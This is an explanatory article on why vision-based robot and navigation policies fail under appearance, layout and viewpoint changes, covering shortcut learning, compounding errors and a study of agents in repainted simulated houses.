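# Out-of-distribution generalisation in embodied AI: why robots that do well in training fail when appearances change

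## How a robot can do well in training and fail elsewhere

Embodied AI systems act through a real or simulated body. Examples include a robot arm that puts away dishes, a car that keeps to a road and a software agent that walks through a rendered house. Out-of-distribution generalisation is their ability to keep doing a task under conditions that their training did not cover. Test conditions within the training range are called in-distribution, and those outside it are out-of-distribution. Many of these systems rely on camera images. They can succeed almost every time in the place where they learned a task, then fail once somebody repaints a wall, moves the camera or changes the lighting. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of test episodes (attempts from start to finish) in which the agent completes the task.

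### Policies and feedback

The learned part of such a system is its policy, the function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. When the observation is an image, the policy normally begins with an encoder, a network that turns the image into a list of numbers (features) that the rest of the policy uses. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions.

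Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, an expert, often a person steering the robot by remote control, demonstrates the task, and the policy learns to reproduce the expert's actions. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning on recorded pairs of observations and actions. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

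The trained policy runs in a closed loop. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a cycle in which sensors measure the body and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller carries it out, and new observations show the physical effect and inform the next decision. A robot that turns too early therefore sees a different corridor from then on, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph. Acting without looking at new images is called open-loop control, and many current policies mix the two. They predict a short run of actions, called an action chunk, and carry out part of it before looking again. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put the longest time that leading systems act without new images at half a second to one second.

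### Layout, visual style and camera

Splitting an environment into parts makes it easier to describe what has changed between training and test. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the contextual Markov decision process, which consists of a family of related environments and a context that specifies one of them and stays fixed during an episode. For an agent with a camera, the context can be divided into a layout g and a visual style v. The layout is where the walls, roads and objects are, and it determines where an episode can start and what happens after each action. The style is colour, texture, material, lighting and background, and it affects only the image. If s is the physical situation at one moment (the layout, with the agent and the objects in their current positions), then the image is o = φ(s, v), where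 φ represents the camera.

We can then define three kinds of change precisely. An appearance shift replaces v with a new style v′ and leaves g unchanged. A layout shift replaces g with g′, so different actions become correct. A viewpoint shift replaces φ, so the camera has a new position or angle but the scene and its colours stay the same.

Outside the laboratory, these changes often occur together. In Kirk and colleagues' driving example, a new town changes the situations the car encounters, weather and time of day change the image, and the road surface changes how the car responds to steering. Benchmarks also combine these changes. Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 10 varied only the image and 9 only the state, while 34 varied several things at once, so a low score in one of those 34 does not show which change caused it.

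The generalisation gap is a policy's performance under training conditions minus its performance under changed conditions. If R(π, C) is the average success rate of policy π over a set of conditions C, the gap is R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test). A policy that succeeds in 95% of training episodes and 60% of altered ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. A small gap does not necessarily mean that a policy generalises well. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, and a decent policy may too if its test conditions happen to be easier. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods first by their test performance in specific settings, with the gap as a supplement.

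### Why appearance and layout are different problems

Repainting the walls of a house where an agent has learned to find objects is a pure appearance shift. Let the policy consist of an encoder E followed by a rule h that picks the action, so that a = h(E(φ(s, v))). If the encoder gives the same features for the same situation in both styles, so that E(φ(s, v)) = E(φ(s, v′)) for every s, the agent takes the same first action as before. The physical world responds as before, so the next situation is also the same. This holds at every step until the episode ends, so the success rate cannot change. The old behaviour would still work in the repainted house, so any failure must come from the encoder not recognising the same situation in the new style.

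This argument fails at its first step when the layout changes. Suppose an agent has memorised a route through one house of ten steps forward, a left turn, and five steps forward. In another house, there is a wall after six steps. Even an encoder that detects the wall perfectly doesn't help, because h has never learned how to use that information. The agent needs a rule that computes a route from the layout, and better vision alone will not provide one.

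After a viewpoint shift, the robot's old movements are still correct, but everything appears in a different place in the image. A policy that has learned to reach 30 centimetres to the left when the cup is at the left edge of the picture will still recognise the cup but reach to the wrong place. Sometimes the new camera position hides the cup altogether, and then no encoder can restore the missing information.

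Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, turned the recognition argument into mathematical bounds. They consider agents that train on clean images and then face a "distractor", a function that may change the agent's colour, the background or the camera pose. The clean and altered cases are hard to compare because a policy's actions influence which states it meets. They therefore draw all the randomness of an episode in advance, as a list of random numbers, and make each later state a fixed function of those numbers and the agent's actions. The two cases can then differ only through the features, apart from small differences in dynamics, which the analysis also allows. The distance between the features before and after the change is the most important factor in the resulting bounds, and experiments on simulated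 control tasks with altered colours and backgrounds supported this.

A small distance does not guarantee a good policy. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every image has a distance of zero, but it gives the agent no information about s. The features have to ignore v and still keep the parts of s that the task depends on.

### How many levels are enough

The obvious remedy for failure on new layouts is to train on many layouts. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how many are needed. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game with randomly generated levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, for 256 million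 time steps each. They then tested every agent on levels it had not seen in training. They ran the experiment five times with each of two networks, a small three-layer one and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN.

| Training levels | Small network: training / new levels | Deeper network: training / new levels | Gap, deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% / 66.8% | 99.4% / 66.6% | 32.8 points |
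| 500 | 97.9% / 70.5% | 99.2% / 80.3% | 18.9 points |
| 1,000 | 95.7% / 72.5% | 97.7% / 84.8% | 12.9 points |
| 4,000 | 90.2% / 78.4% | 97.7% / 95.9% | 1.8 points |
| 16,000 | 89.2% / 87.6% | 98.0% / 97.8% | 0.3 points |
| Unlimited | 90.9% / 90.0% | 98.1% / 98.3% | none |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but failed a third of new ones. The gap closed only with thousands of training levels, more than earlier work on transfer had used. The narrowing gap overstates the small network's improvement, because its training score fell by ten points while its test score rose by twenty-one. The number of levels needed also depends on the task. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap nearly disappeared with 64,000.

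These 2018 results come from networks that are tiny by present standards, so the thresholds are outdated. A more important limit is that the training and test levels came from the same generator, so the gap in performance is in-distribution. It measures whether the agent has memorised particular levels, but cannot show what happens when something changes that the generator never varied.

### Why a training score cannot expose a shortcut

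The generator always put the coin on the same side of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level, old or new. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this arrangement and then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level because they had learned to go right. A cue like this, which predicts the correct action in the training data but not elsewhere, is a shortcut.

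Another experiment by the same group separates colour from shape. An agent learns to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. It could succeed by heading for anything yellow or by heading for any line. Because the yellow line is the only target in training, both rules produce the same moves and earn the same reward, so training cannot favour either one. Testing the agent on a million new mazes would not distinguish the rules either, as long as each maze contained a yellow line. If the maze instead contains a yellow gem and a red line, the colour rule leads to the gem and the shape rule to the line. If the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, the colour rule's success rate drops from 100% to roughly zero, while the shape rule's stays at 100%. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent took the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line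 was in its way.

It would be odd to call the agent's choice a mistake, because nothing in the training data indicated that the designer preferred shape. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy classifier for stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when position no longer predicted the answer. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have solved the original test, and only data that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish such rules.

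Agents that act over time have more shortcuts available, because many things on a screen change as the task progresses. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where reward comes from moving forward. Their agents attended strongly to the scoreboard and timer. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target reward on the 47 training levels. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average score on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The researchers use the term "observational overfitting" for any case in which a policy relies on properties of the observation that have no bearing on how the environment works.

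Song and colleagues' simplest model shows why training cannot prevent a policy from failing on new levels. The observation contains the state twice, encoded once in a way that all levels share and once in a way specific to the level. A linear policy can put weight α on the shared copy and 1 − α on the level-specific copy. On a single training level, every value of α produces the same actions, so every value is optimal. On a new level, the level-specific copy is scrambled, and only α = 1 still works. Song and colleagues proved for a one-step version that ordinary gradient descent from a random start does not remove the unwanted weight on the level-specific copy. In simulations, the gap between performance on training levels and new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

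The examples so far involve games and small networks, but the effect persists in recent robot policies trained on far more data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a VLA with extensive pretraining on robot data, on a real arm with two cameras. During fine-tuning, one instruction appeared only with the first camera's view and another only with the second's. When they swapped the pairing, the policy tended to ignore the instruction and carry out the task previously paired with that camera. It succeeded in 20% of these trials.

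They also derived a formula for the statistical dependence between such an irrelevant factor and the task. Suppose a dataset has two equally large halves that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and task and viewpoint are independent within each half. The viewpoint then reveals which half a recording comes from, which is one bit of information about the task. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), the dependence is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within both halves, in bits. With a single task and a single viewpoint per half, C is 0 and the dependence is 1. With two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints in each half, C is 4 and the dependence drops to one half. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so recording the same two halves a thousand times would not reduce the dependence.

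A little training data that separates the cues can help a great deal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the tendency to run past it. An agent that always ran right would still have collected the coin in at least 98% of those training levels, so its score would have been almost the same as that of an agent that sought the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment and found that agents whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level coped with coins anywhere. The amount of data needed varies, however. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the corner of a maze, the agents kept using the corner as their cue until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

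### How small errors build up

A change in appearance can make a robot fail most episodes even if its policy still chooses the right action at almost every step. Suppose each step carries an independent probability ε of an error from which the robot cannot recover. An episode of T steps then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^T. If a new wall colour raised ε from 0.1% to 1%, the success rate over 200 steps would fall from about 82% to about 13%, but the higher error rate would barely show in a test of single actions.

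Both assumptions are doubtful. Errors cluster, because a policy that misreads one image of an unfamiliar room is likely to misread the next. If a robot erred in 10% of steps in one room out of ten and never in the others, its average error rate would still be 1%, but about 90% of episodes would succeed. Robots may also recover from errors. If a robot corrects a share r of its errors, its effective error rate is ε(1 − r), so one that errs in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors would succeed in 82% of episodes.

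In imitation learning, one mistake is likely to lead to more, because the policy has practised only on situations that the expert reached, and a mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went. The policy is then out of distribution even though nobody has changed the environment. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the expert's own states, it can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert, on average, over T steps. This is because there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and a first mistake may spoil up to T later steps. With ε = 0.1% and T = 200, the bound is 40 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if each error affected only its own step.

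Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learned policy act, asks the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, adds those answers to the training set and trains again. This bounds the excess cost at about uTε, where ε is now measured on the states that the policy itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T, but if one mistake ruins the task, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

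In later theory, the penalty for long episodes depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work by Foster and colleagues in which changing the training loss was enough to remove the penalty for discrete actions. Robots' actions are continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of simple policies can then grow exponentially with episode length, even in systems that look harmless. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid this growth. In experiments, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a strong dependence on episode length for behaviour cloning and a weaker one for DAgger, which it attributes to the chance to recover.

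In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether today's robot policies recover from small errors. He added a small error to one action in each of twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank, first with the policy acting blind and then with it looking and replanning at every step. When the policy acted blind, the measurement was inconclusive for most states. In the remaining states, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and replanning seldom turned growth into clear decay. Camera feedback therefore makes correction possible but does not guarantee it, and Goyal concludes that training has to include deviations for the policy to recover from.

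Robots can also fail because human demonstrators act on what they remember, while most policies receive only the last frame or two. Zeng and colleagues compared this mismatch with compounding errors and found that, in their tasks, the mismatch had much more influence on how long a policy should act before getting a new observation.

### Preparing for conditions nobody has seen

Domain generalisation means trying to prepare a model for unseen conditions without any data from them, whereas domain adaptation uses some data from the new conditions to adjust the model. Only domain generalisation fits a robot that has to work on its first day in an unfamiliar building. No method can work for every possible environment, because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, one can always construct environments in which nothing learned in training carries over. Every method therefore relies on an assumption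 about what will stay the same. Domain randomisation, for example, relies on the assumption that reality will look like one more random variation of a simulator.

Image classifiers face a similar problem, and by 2020 researchers had proposed many specialised algorithms for domain generalisation, each with its own datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common test bed with seven datasets and nine baseline algorithms. They found that plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training data, matched or beat the specialised methods when carefully implemented. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its trained versions. That choice is hard because researchers by definition have no data from the new conditions and, as the yellow line illustrates,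 cannot use data from the old ones to tell a shortcut from the intended rule.

DomainBed tests models on one image at a time, so its results do not automatically transfer to a policy whose errors affect its later input. It still provides a fair baseline and shifts attention from the algorithm to the data. On the real arm with two cameras, Xing and colleagues kept the same model and added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success on the swapped pairings rose from 20% to 75%. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position instead raised it to 55%. Variety alone did not help. When they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten in a simulated version but gave each task its own viewpoint, success under swapped conditions fell to zero because the policy could again identify each task from its viewpoint.

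## Finding an object in a repainted house

In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) tested how much agents depend on appearance. They trained agents to find an object in one simulated house, then changed the look of that house one feature at a time and counted how often the same agents still reached the object.

### Five houses and eight types of agent

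The houses come from ProcTHOR, a program that generates floor plans and furnishes them. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (*ProcTHOR*, 2022) designed it so that agents could train in many homes. Their standard set has 10,000 houses, with walls in 40 plain colours or 122 textures and floors in 55 materials. Srivastava and colleagues used only five houses and trained each agent in one, with one paint scheme and one goal object that never moved. The goal was a bed in three houses, a fridge in another and a television in the last.

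The task is object-goal navigation (ObjectNav), in which an agent must reach an object of a named type. At each step the agent receives a camera image and moves forward 25 cm, turns by 30 degrees or tilts its camera by 30 degrees. An episode succeeds as soon as the goal object is in view and within 1.5 metres, and fails after 200 steps. The researchers kept a fifth of the floor positions out of training and drew 25 starting poses from them. They used the same poses in every version of the house, so even in the unchanged house the agent is tested from places where it never started during training.

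They made six kinds of change:

- new materials on walls, floors and ceilings ("surfaces")
- different indoor lighting
- a different sky, which also alters the light inside the rooms
- a different-looking goal object
- different-looking versions of the other objects
- clutter, meaning two to eight small objects placed on existing surfaces

After each change, the researchers checked in the simulator that the agent could reach the same floor positions, including every starting pose, and that the number of goal objects was the same. New surfaces, lighting and skies change only appearance. The object changes also alter shape, because they replace one 3D model with another of the same type. Swapping the goal changed the distance an agent had to walk by up to 49 cm.

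Five of the eight agent types use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns which actions earn rewards without predicting what will happen next. Plain PPO trains its encoder from scratch together with the rest of the policy. PPO+Aug does the same, but on images whose colours vary at random. The other three PPO agents each use a frozen encoder (I-JEPA, MAE or DINOv2), a network that other researchers had already trained on large image collections and whose parameters no longer change.

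The remaining three types learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing the images it receives. TD-MPC2 predicts only features and rewards, and chooses each action by comparing many imagined action sequences. TD-MPC2+DINOv2 is TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 features as input. Each type had five training runs with different random seeds in each of the five houses, which makes 200 agents across all types. Each agent trained for 300,000 steps.

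### What each change cost

| Change | Mean of eight agent types | PPO | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2+DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| Clutter | 94% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Lighting | 92% | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Sky | 89% | 75% | 93% | 98% |
| Other objects | 90% | 86% | 98% | 97% |
| Goal object | 86% | 58% | 98% | 98% |
| Surfaces | 66% | 59% | 75% | 89% |

These averages leave out five DreamerV3 runs that never learned the original house. The goal-object row covers four houses, because the fifth had no replacement bed with the same footprint.

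New surfaces lowered mean success by 28 points, far more than any other change. With any one house left out, they still lowered it by 21 to 33 points on average, and no other change lowered it by more than 10. The effect varied widely between houses. Repainting lowered mean success from 96% to 87% in the fridge house and from 90% to 32% in one of the bed houses. Each house received only one repaint, so it is unclear whether these differences come from the houses or from the paint chosen for them.

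The researchers then combined the changes by adding them one at a time, starting with the one that did the least harm when tested alone and ending with the one that did the most.

| Agent | Original house | + clutter | + lighting and sky | + all objects | + surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 94% | 93% | 71% | 44% | 29% |
| PPO+Aug | 93% | 93% | 84% | 61% | 34% |
| PPO+I-JEPA | 90% | 89% | 87% | 64% | 37% |
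| PPO+MAE | 92% | 92% | 76% | 58% | 25% |
| PPO+DINOv2 | 92% | 91% | 89% | 80% | 66% |
| DreamerV3 | 77% | 77% | 80% | 84% | 67% |
| TD-MPC2 | 99% | 99% | 88% | 79% | 51% |
| TD-MPC2+DINOv2 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 96% | 83% |

With everything changed, success ranged from 25% for PPO+MAE (92% in the original house) to 83% for TD-MPC2+DINOv2 (99% in the original house). Results again varied widely between houses. PPO kept 79% success in the smallest one, but no agent type exceeded 50% in the worst bed house. New furniture probably didn't cause DreamerV3's rise in the middle of the ladder, since this table includes the runs that had failed to learn the original house.

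### A different bed

Replacing only the goal object lowered PPO's success rate from 94% to 58%, as large a drop as repainting the whole house caused. PPO+Aug, which also trains its own encoder, fell to 78%, and every other type stayed at 82% or above. In houses where surfaces, lighting, sky and the other objects had already changed, a new goal object lowered PPO's success rate from 37% to 17% and PPO+Aug's from 38% to 23%, while the other types lost at most 9 points.

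A PPO agent in a bed house had seen only one bed, so recognising that bed earned it the same reward as recognising beds in general. The yellow line in Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment was similarly ambiguous. Pretraining on large and varied image collections gave the frozen encoders an advantage, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because DreamerV3 and plain TD-MPC2 scored 98% with the new goal object without it.

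Srivastava and colleagues reject the new object's shape as a simpler explanation. In the fridge house, where the goal's surface moved most, PPO fell from 94% to 33% but TD-MPC2 stayed at 99%, so the task was clearly still feasible. PPO may still have reacted to the new shape as well as to the new colours. The study's averages imply that PPO lost almost nothing in the television house, the only one of the four where the swap left walking distances unchanged.

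### Predicting failure from the image

If agents failed whenever their images changed a lot, engineers could estimate the risk of a new building from a few photographs. To test this idea, Srivastava and colleagues made a histogram of the pixels from the 25 starting views for each colour channel. They then computed how far the pixel values would have to move, on average, to turn the old histogram into the new one. They measured this distance in grey levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

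Replacing the goal object shifted the colour distribution by about one grey level and lowered PPO's success rate by 36 points. New lighting shifted the colours by 5.6 levels, and the success rate fell by about one point. The new sky caused almost the same shift as the lighting, 5.4 levels, but the success rate fell by 19 points. In one of the bed houses, the repaint shifted the colours by 71 levels and lowered PPO's success rate by 14 points, while the new bed shifted them by one level and lowered the rate by 41 points.

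Larger colour shifts went with larger average losses of success, mostly because repaints caused the largest of both. Within a house, the rank correlation between the two was 0.73 across all changes, where 1 means that they put the changes in the same order and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.37 among changes without a repaint and 0.11 among those with one. The repaint in the television house moved colours by only 8.5 levels but lowered mean success to 63%, about the same as the 71-level repaint did in the bed house.

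A colour histogram ignores where colours appear, so it does not show whether the altered pixels belong to the bed or to a picture on the wall. Comparing the images pixel by pixel keeps some information about location, and this measure correlated more strongly with the losses (0.86 overall and 0.62 without repaints), though it is still only a rough guide. Image statistics can show that a building looks unlike the training house, but not that a small change is harmless, because that depends on which pixels the policy uses.

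Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues had earlier found a related problem with degraded camera images in *ROBUSTNAV* (2021). They applied seven corruptions to the camera images of simulated navigation agents in unfamiliar apartments. In one task, PointGoal navigation, the agent knows the goal's coordinates and has to find a way there. They compared the agents' results with those of an image classifier of the same type as the agents' encoder.

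| Corruption | Classifier accuracy | PointGoal success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 98.8% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 19.7% | 33.6% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 9.4% | 75.9% |
| Speckle noise | 7.8% | 67.4% |

The classifier performed best with the dirty lens, which was the worst of the three image problems for navigation. A ranking of image problems based on photo classification therefore does not apply to a robot. Agents that also had an undamaged depth sensor reached 98.9% with the dirty lens.

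These agents are now dated, and later ones vary in robustness. *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents* (Rajic, 2022) tested two successful entries from a 2021 competition and found that the one whose designers had worked on robustness handled several corruptions easily. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent agents, several of them built on large pretrained models. Low light combined with sensor noise lowered the success rates of two camera-only agents by about 30 points. VLFM, which builds a map from depth readings and uses a pretrained vision-language model, kept an average of 94% of its normal success rate across corruptions.

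### Single effects do not add up

Adding up the losses from single changes does not predict the loss when the changes occur together, so testing one change at a time is not enough. For PPO, the losses from separate changes to surfaces, lighting, sky, objects and clutter sum to 94 points, which would leave no successful episodes, but the combined loss was 64 points. For TD-MPC2, the single losses sum to 34 points, but the combined loss was 45.

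Part of the reason is that an episode can fail only once. If the new sky and the new walls would each have made the same episode fail, a sum counts it twice. A better simple model assumes that each change independently makes a fixed share of episodes fail, so the surviving shares multiply. Using the averages in the first table, this model predicts about 30% success for PPO under the full change, close to the measured 29%. It predicts about 67% for TD-MPC2, but the measured value was 53%. So some changes did more harm to TD-MPC2 in combination than their separate effects would suggest. Perhaps familiar furniture helped it recognise a repainted room until the furniture changed too, though the study did not test that.

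How much a change appears to matter also depends on when it is added in the cumulative test. New surfaces lowered PPO's success rate by 35 points on their own, but by only 15 when added last, after the earlier changes had already removed most of its success. The cumulative test alone would have made surfaces look less important than objects for this agent.

### Colour augmentation and frozen encoders

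PPO+Aug trained with brightness, contrast, saturation and hue set at random for each episode. The researchers compared it with plain PPO on their original sequence of tests, which first changes surfaces, lighting and sky together and then adds objects and clutter. Both agents scored 52% on the first test. With new objects added, PPO+Aug scored 35% and PPO 29%. Relative to each agent's score in the original house, the advantage of augmentation was 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 14, so there may be no real advantage.

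Halfway through training, augmentation had looked much better.

| Training steps | PPO: original house / changed house | PPO+Aug: original house / changed house |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 92% / 27% | 84% / 47% |
| 300,000 | 93% / 29% | 93% / 35% |

The changed house has new surfaces, lighting, sky and objects. In the second half of training, PPO+Aug gained 9 points in the training house but lost 12 in the changed one, a decline that testing only in the training house would have missed.

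Augmentation helped with some single changes. PPO+Aug scored 87% under the new sky, compared with 75% for PPO, and beat PPO by 20 points with a new goal object. But after a repaint, both scored 59%. A likely reason is that the augmentation tints the whole picture, much as a new sky does, whereas a repaint changes the walls' textures and their colour relative to the furniture.

The choice of frozen encoder mattered more. On the first rung of the original ladder, PPO scored 72% with DINOv2, 47% with I-JEPA and 35% with MAE, compared with 52% when it trained its own encoder. A frozen pretrained encoder therefore does not guarantee robustness. I-JEPA and MAE have the same architecture and differ in how they were pretrained, but DINOv2 is also larger and learned from more images, so this comparison cannot show why it did best.

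TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 features did best, with 88% on the same rung. Its remaining weakness was changed surfaces, mainly in two houses. Repainting alone lowered its score by at most 4 points in three of the houses, but from 100% to 70% in the worst bed house and from 99% to 87% in the television house. Its lead over PPO with the same features may not come from planning, because the two agents also differ in learning algorithm and number of trainable parameters. Plain TD-MPC2 works from smaller images and three frames at a time.

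### What the agents may have memorised

Every agent in this study was trained in one house, where the goal never moved. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have partly memorised the goal's location and may have used the appearance of surfaces to work out where they were. An agent that starts in an unfamiliar corner has no map or compass, but if the bed is always in the same place, it only needs to recognise the room it is in. A rule such as "where the floor is dark and the wall is green, turn left" will then get it to the bed. After a repaint, this agent can no longer tell where it is, even if its encoder still identifies every wall and doorway correctly.

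Earlier experiments make this plausible. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) trained agents in simulated mazes for *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*. When the maze and the goal stayed the same, the agents took nearly the shortest path from random starting points, because they had learned the goal's location in training. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents in new mazes showed no sign of using a goal's location, once found, to return to it faster. Background scenery can also serve as a position cue. Song and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen influenced their *Sonic* agents, and found that clouds and background textures stood out along with the timer. They suggest this is because the background scrolls as the character advances.

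The drop in success after a repaint is real under either explanation, but the explanation determines how widely the result applies. If the encoders failed to detect walls and free space under new paint, agents trained in many houses might have the same weakness. If the agents failed because they had lost their landmarks, the result applies mainly to robots that have memorised one building, such as a household robot whose owner redecorates. An agent searching for a bed in a house it has never seen cannot rely on memorised wall colours. The usual ProcTHOR training also discourages such memorisation, because it uses thousands of houses and can give objects new colours and materials each time a house loads.

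The goal-object result is similarly ambiguous. The new bed stood where the old one had been, so PPO's drop in performance shows that it had not simply memorised a location. TD-MPC2 could have scored 98% either by recognising the new bed or by ignoring it and walking to the usual place. Moving the bed would distinguish between these explanations, as moving the cheese did in the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues.

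The scoring was also lenient, because an episode counted as a success as soon as the agent came close enough with the goal in view. Many ObjectNav tests require the agent to declare that it has arrived. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that agents were worse at declaring arrival when their images were corrupted. When they ended episodes automatically at the goal, success rose by 7 points with clean images and by 14 points with blurred images and drifting motion. Repainting the houses might therefore have reduced success more under the stricter rule.

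### When the robot knows where the goal is

PointGoal navigation removes much of this ambiguity. The robot receives the goal's position relative to itself at every step, so it need not recognise the goal or remember where it is, and it uses the camera mainly to avoid obstacles. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated wheeled robot in a single photo studio. The policies had the same design but different frozen encoders, with five training runs per encoder. The team then replaced the floor and background with two plain colours without changing the geometry. In harder tests, the robot had to navigate seven unfamiliar indoor and outdoor scenes, first with plain floors and then with textured ones.

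| Encoder | Training scene | Recoloured | New scenes, plain floor | New scenes, textured floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 93% | 37% | 18% | 7% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 87% | 52% | 24% | 7% |
| DINOv2 | 82% | 43% | 37% | 15% |
| CRL | 88% | 0% | 9% | 10% |
| SimCLR, trained on the team's data | 82% | 39% | 51% | 46% |
| The team's encoder | 84% | 83% | 78% | 49% |

Training scores did not predict how well the encoders performed after recolouring. MAE had the highest score in the studio and lost 56 points after recolouring. CRL, an encoder made specifically for navigation, fell from 88% to zero. The team's own encoder had a mid-range training score and lost about one point.

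The team built its encoder with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to images that belong together and different features to the rest. They first recorded a robot's trajectories and replayed them in several virtual environments with identical geometry but different looks. This yielded pairs of images taken from the same position in differently decorated places. For images i and j that form such a pair, the encoder minimises

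L = −log [ exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ) ],

where s is the similarity between the features of two images and the sum runs over all other images in the batch. The loss falls when the pair's similarity rises or when the similarity to unrelated images falls. The temperature τ controls how strongly the encoder pushes unrelated images apart.

Ordinary contrastive learning uses the same temperature for every pair of images. When two unrelated images show almost the same arrangement of obstacles, the encoder therefore learns to separate situations that call for the same action. To avoid this, the team used simulated LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, to score how alike the surroundings are on a scale from 0 to 1. An unrelated pair with LiDAR similarity g gets the temperature τ = 0.1 + 9.9g, so the encoder pushes their representations apart strongly when the geometry is completely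 different (τ = 0.1) and very weakly when it is nearly identical (τ close to 10). The robot needs LiDAR only for this stage and later navigates with its camera alone.

The last part of the method is to train the encoder and the policy in different environments. The encoder learns in virtual warehouses and is then frozen while the policy learns in the photo studio. Visual shortcuts that worked in the warehouses are of little use in the studio, so the policy is less likely to rely on them.

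Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that this mismatch helped more than the LiDAR. With an encoder trained only on the matched pairs, success averaged 50% over the new scenes. Adding the mismatch raised this to 60%, and adding the LiDAR-based temperature raised it to 64%. That last gain of 4 points is small compared with the spread of about 8 points between training runs. The recoloured test also favoured the method, because the encoder's training data included warehouses without their floor or background. On textured floors, which were not in the training data, the encoder's lead over SimCLR shrank to 4 points, again well within the spread.

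Adding domain randomisation while the policy was learning lowered success from 64% to 54%. The researchers attribute this to the randomisation, which varied the colours of plain floors but never included textured ones, so the policies adapted to plain floors. In ten trials on a real robot, the policy reached the goal in 60% of indoor runs and 40% of outdoor runs without further training. It failed mainly by hitting new kinds of obstacles, such as a small square kerb.

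## Following instructions in an unseen building

Each agent in the repainted-house study trained in one building. In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent trains in dozens of buildings and follows written directions, such as "leave the bedroom, walk down the hall and stop beside the sofa". The main test is in buildings the agent has never entered, where both appearance and layout are new. Agents have long succeeded less often in these buildings than in the ones they trained in.

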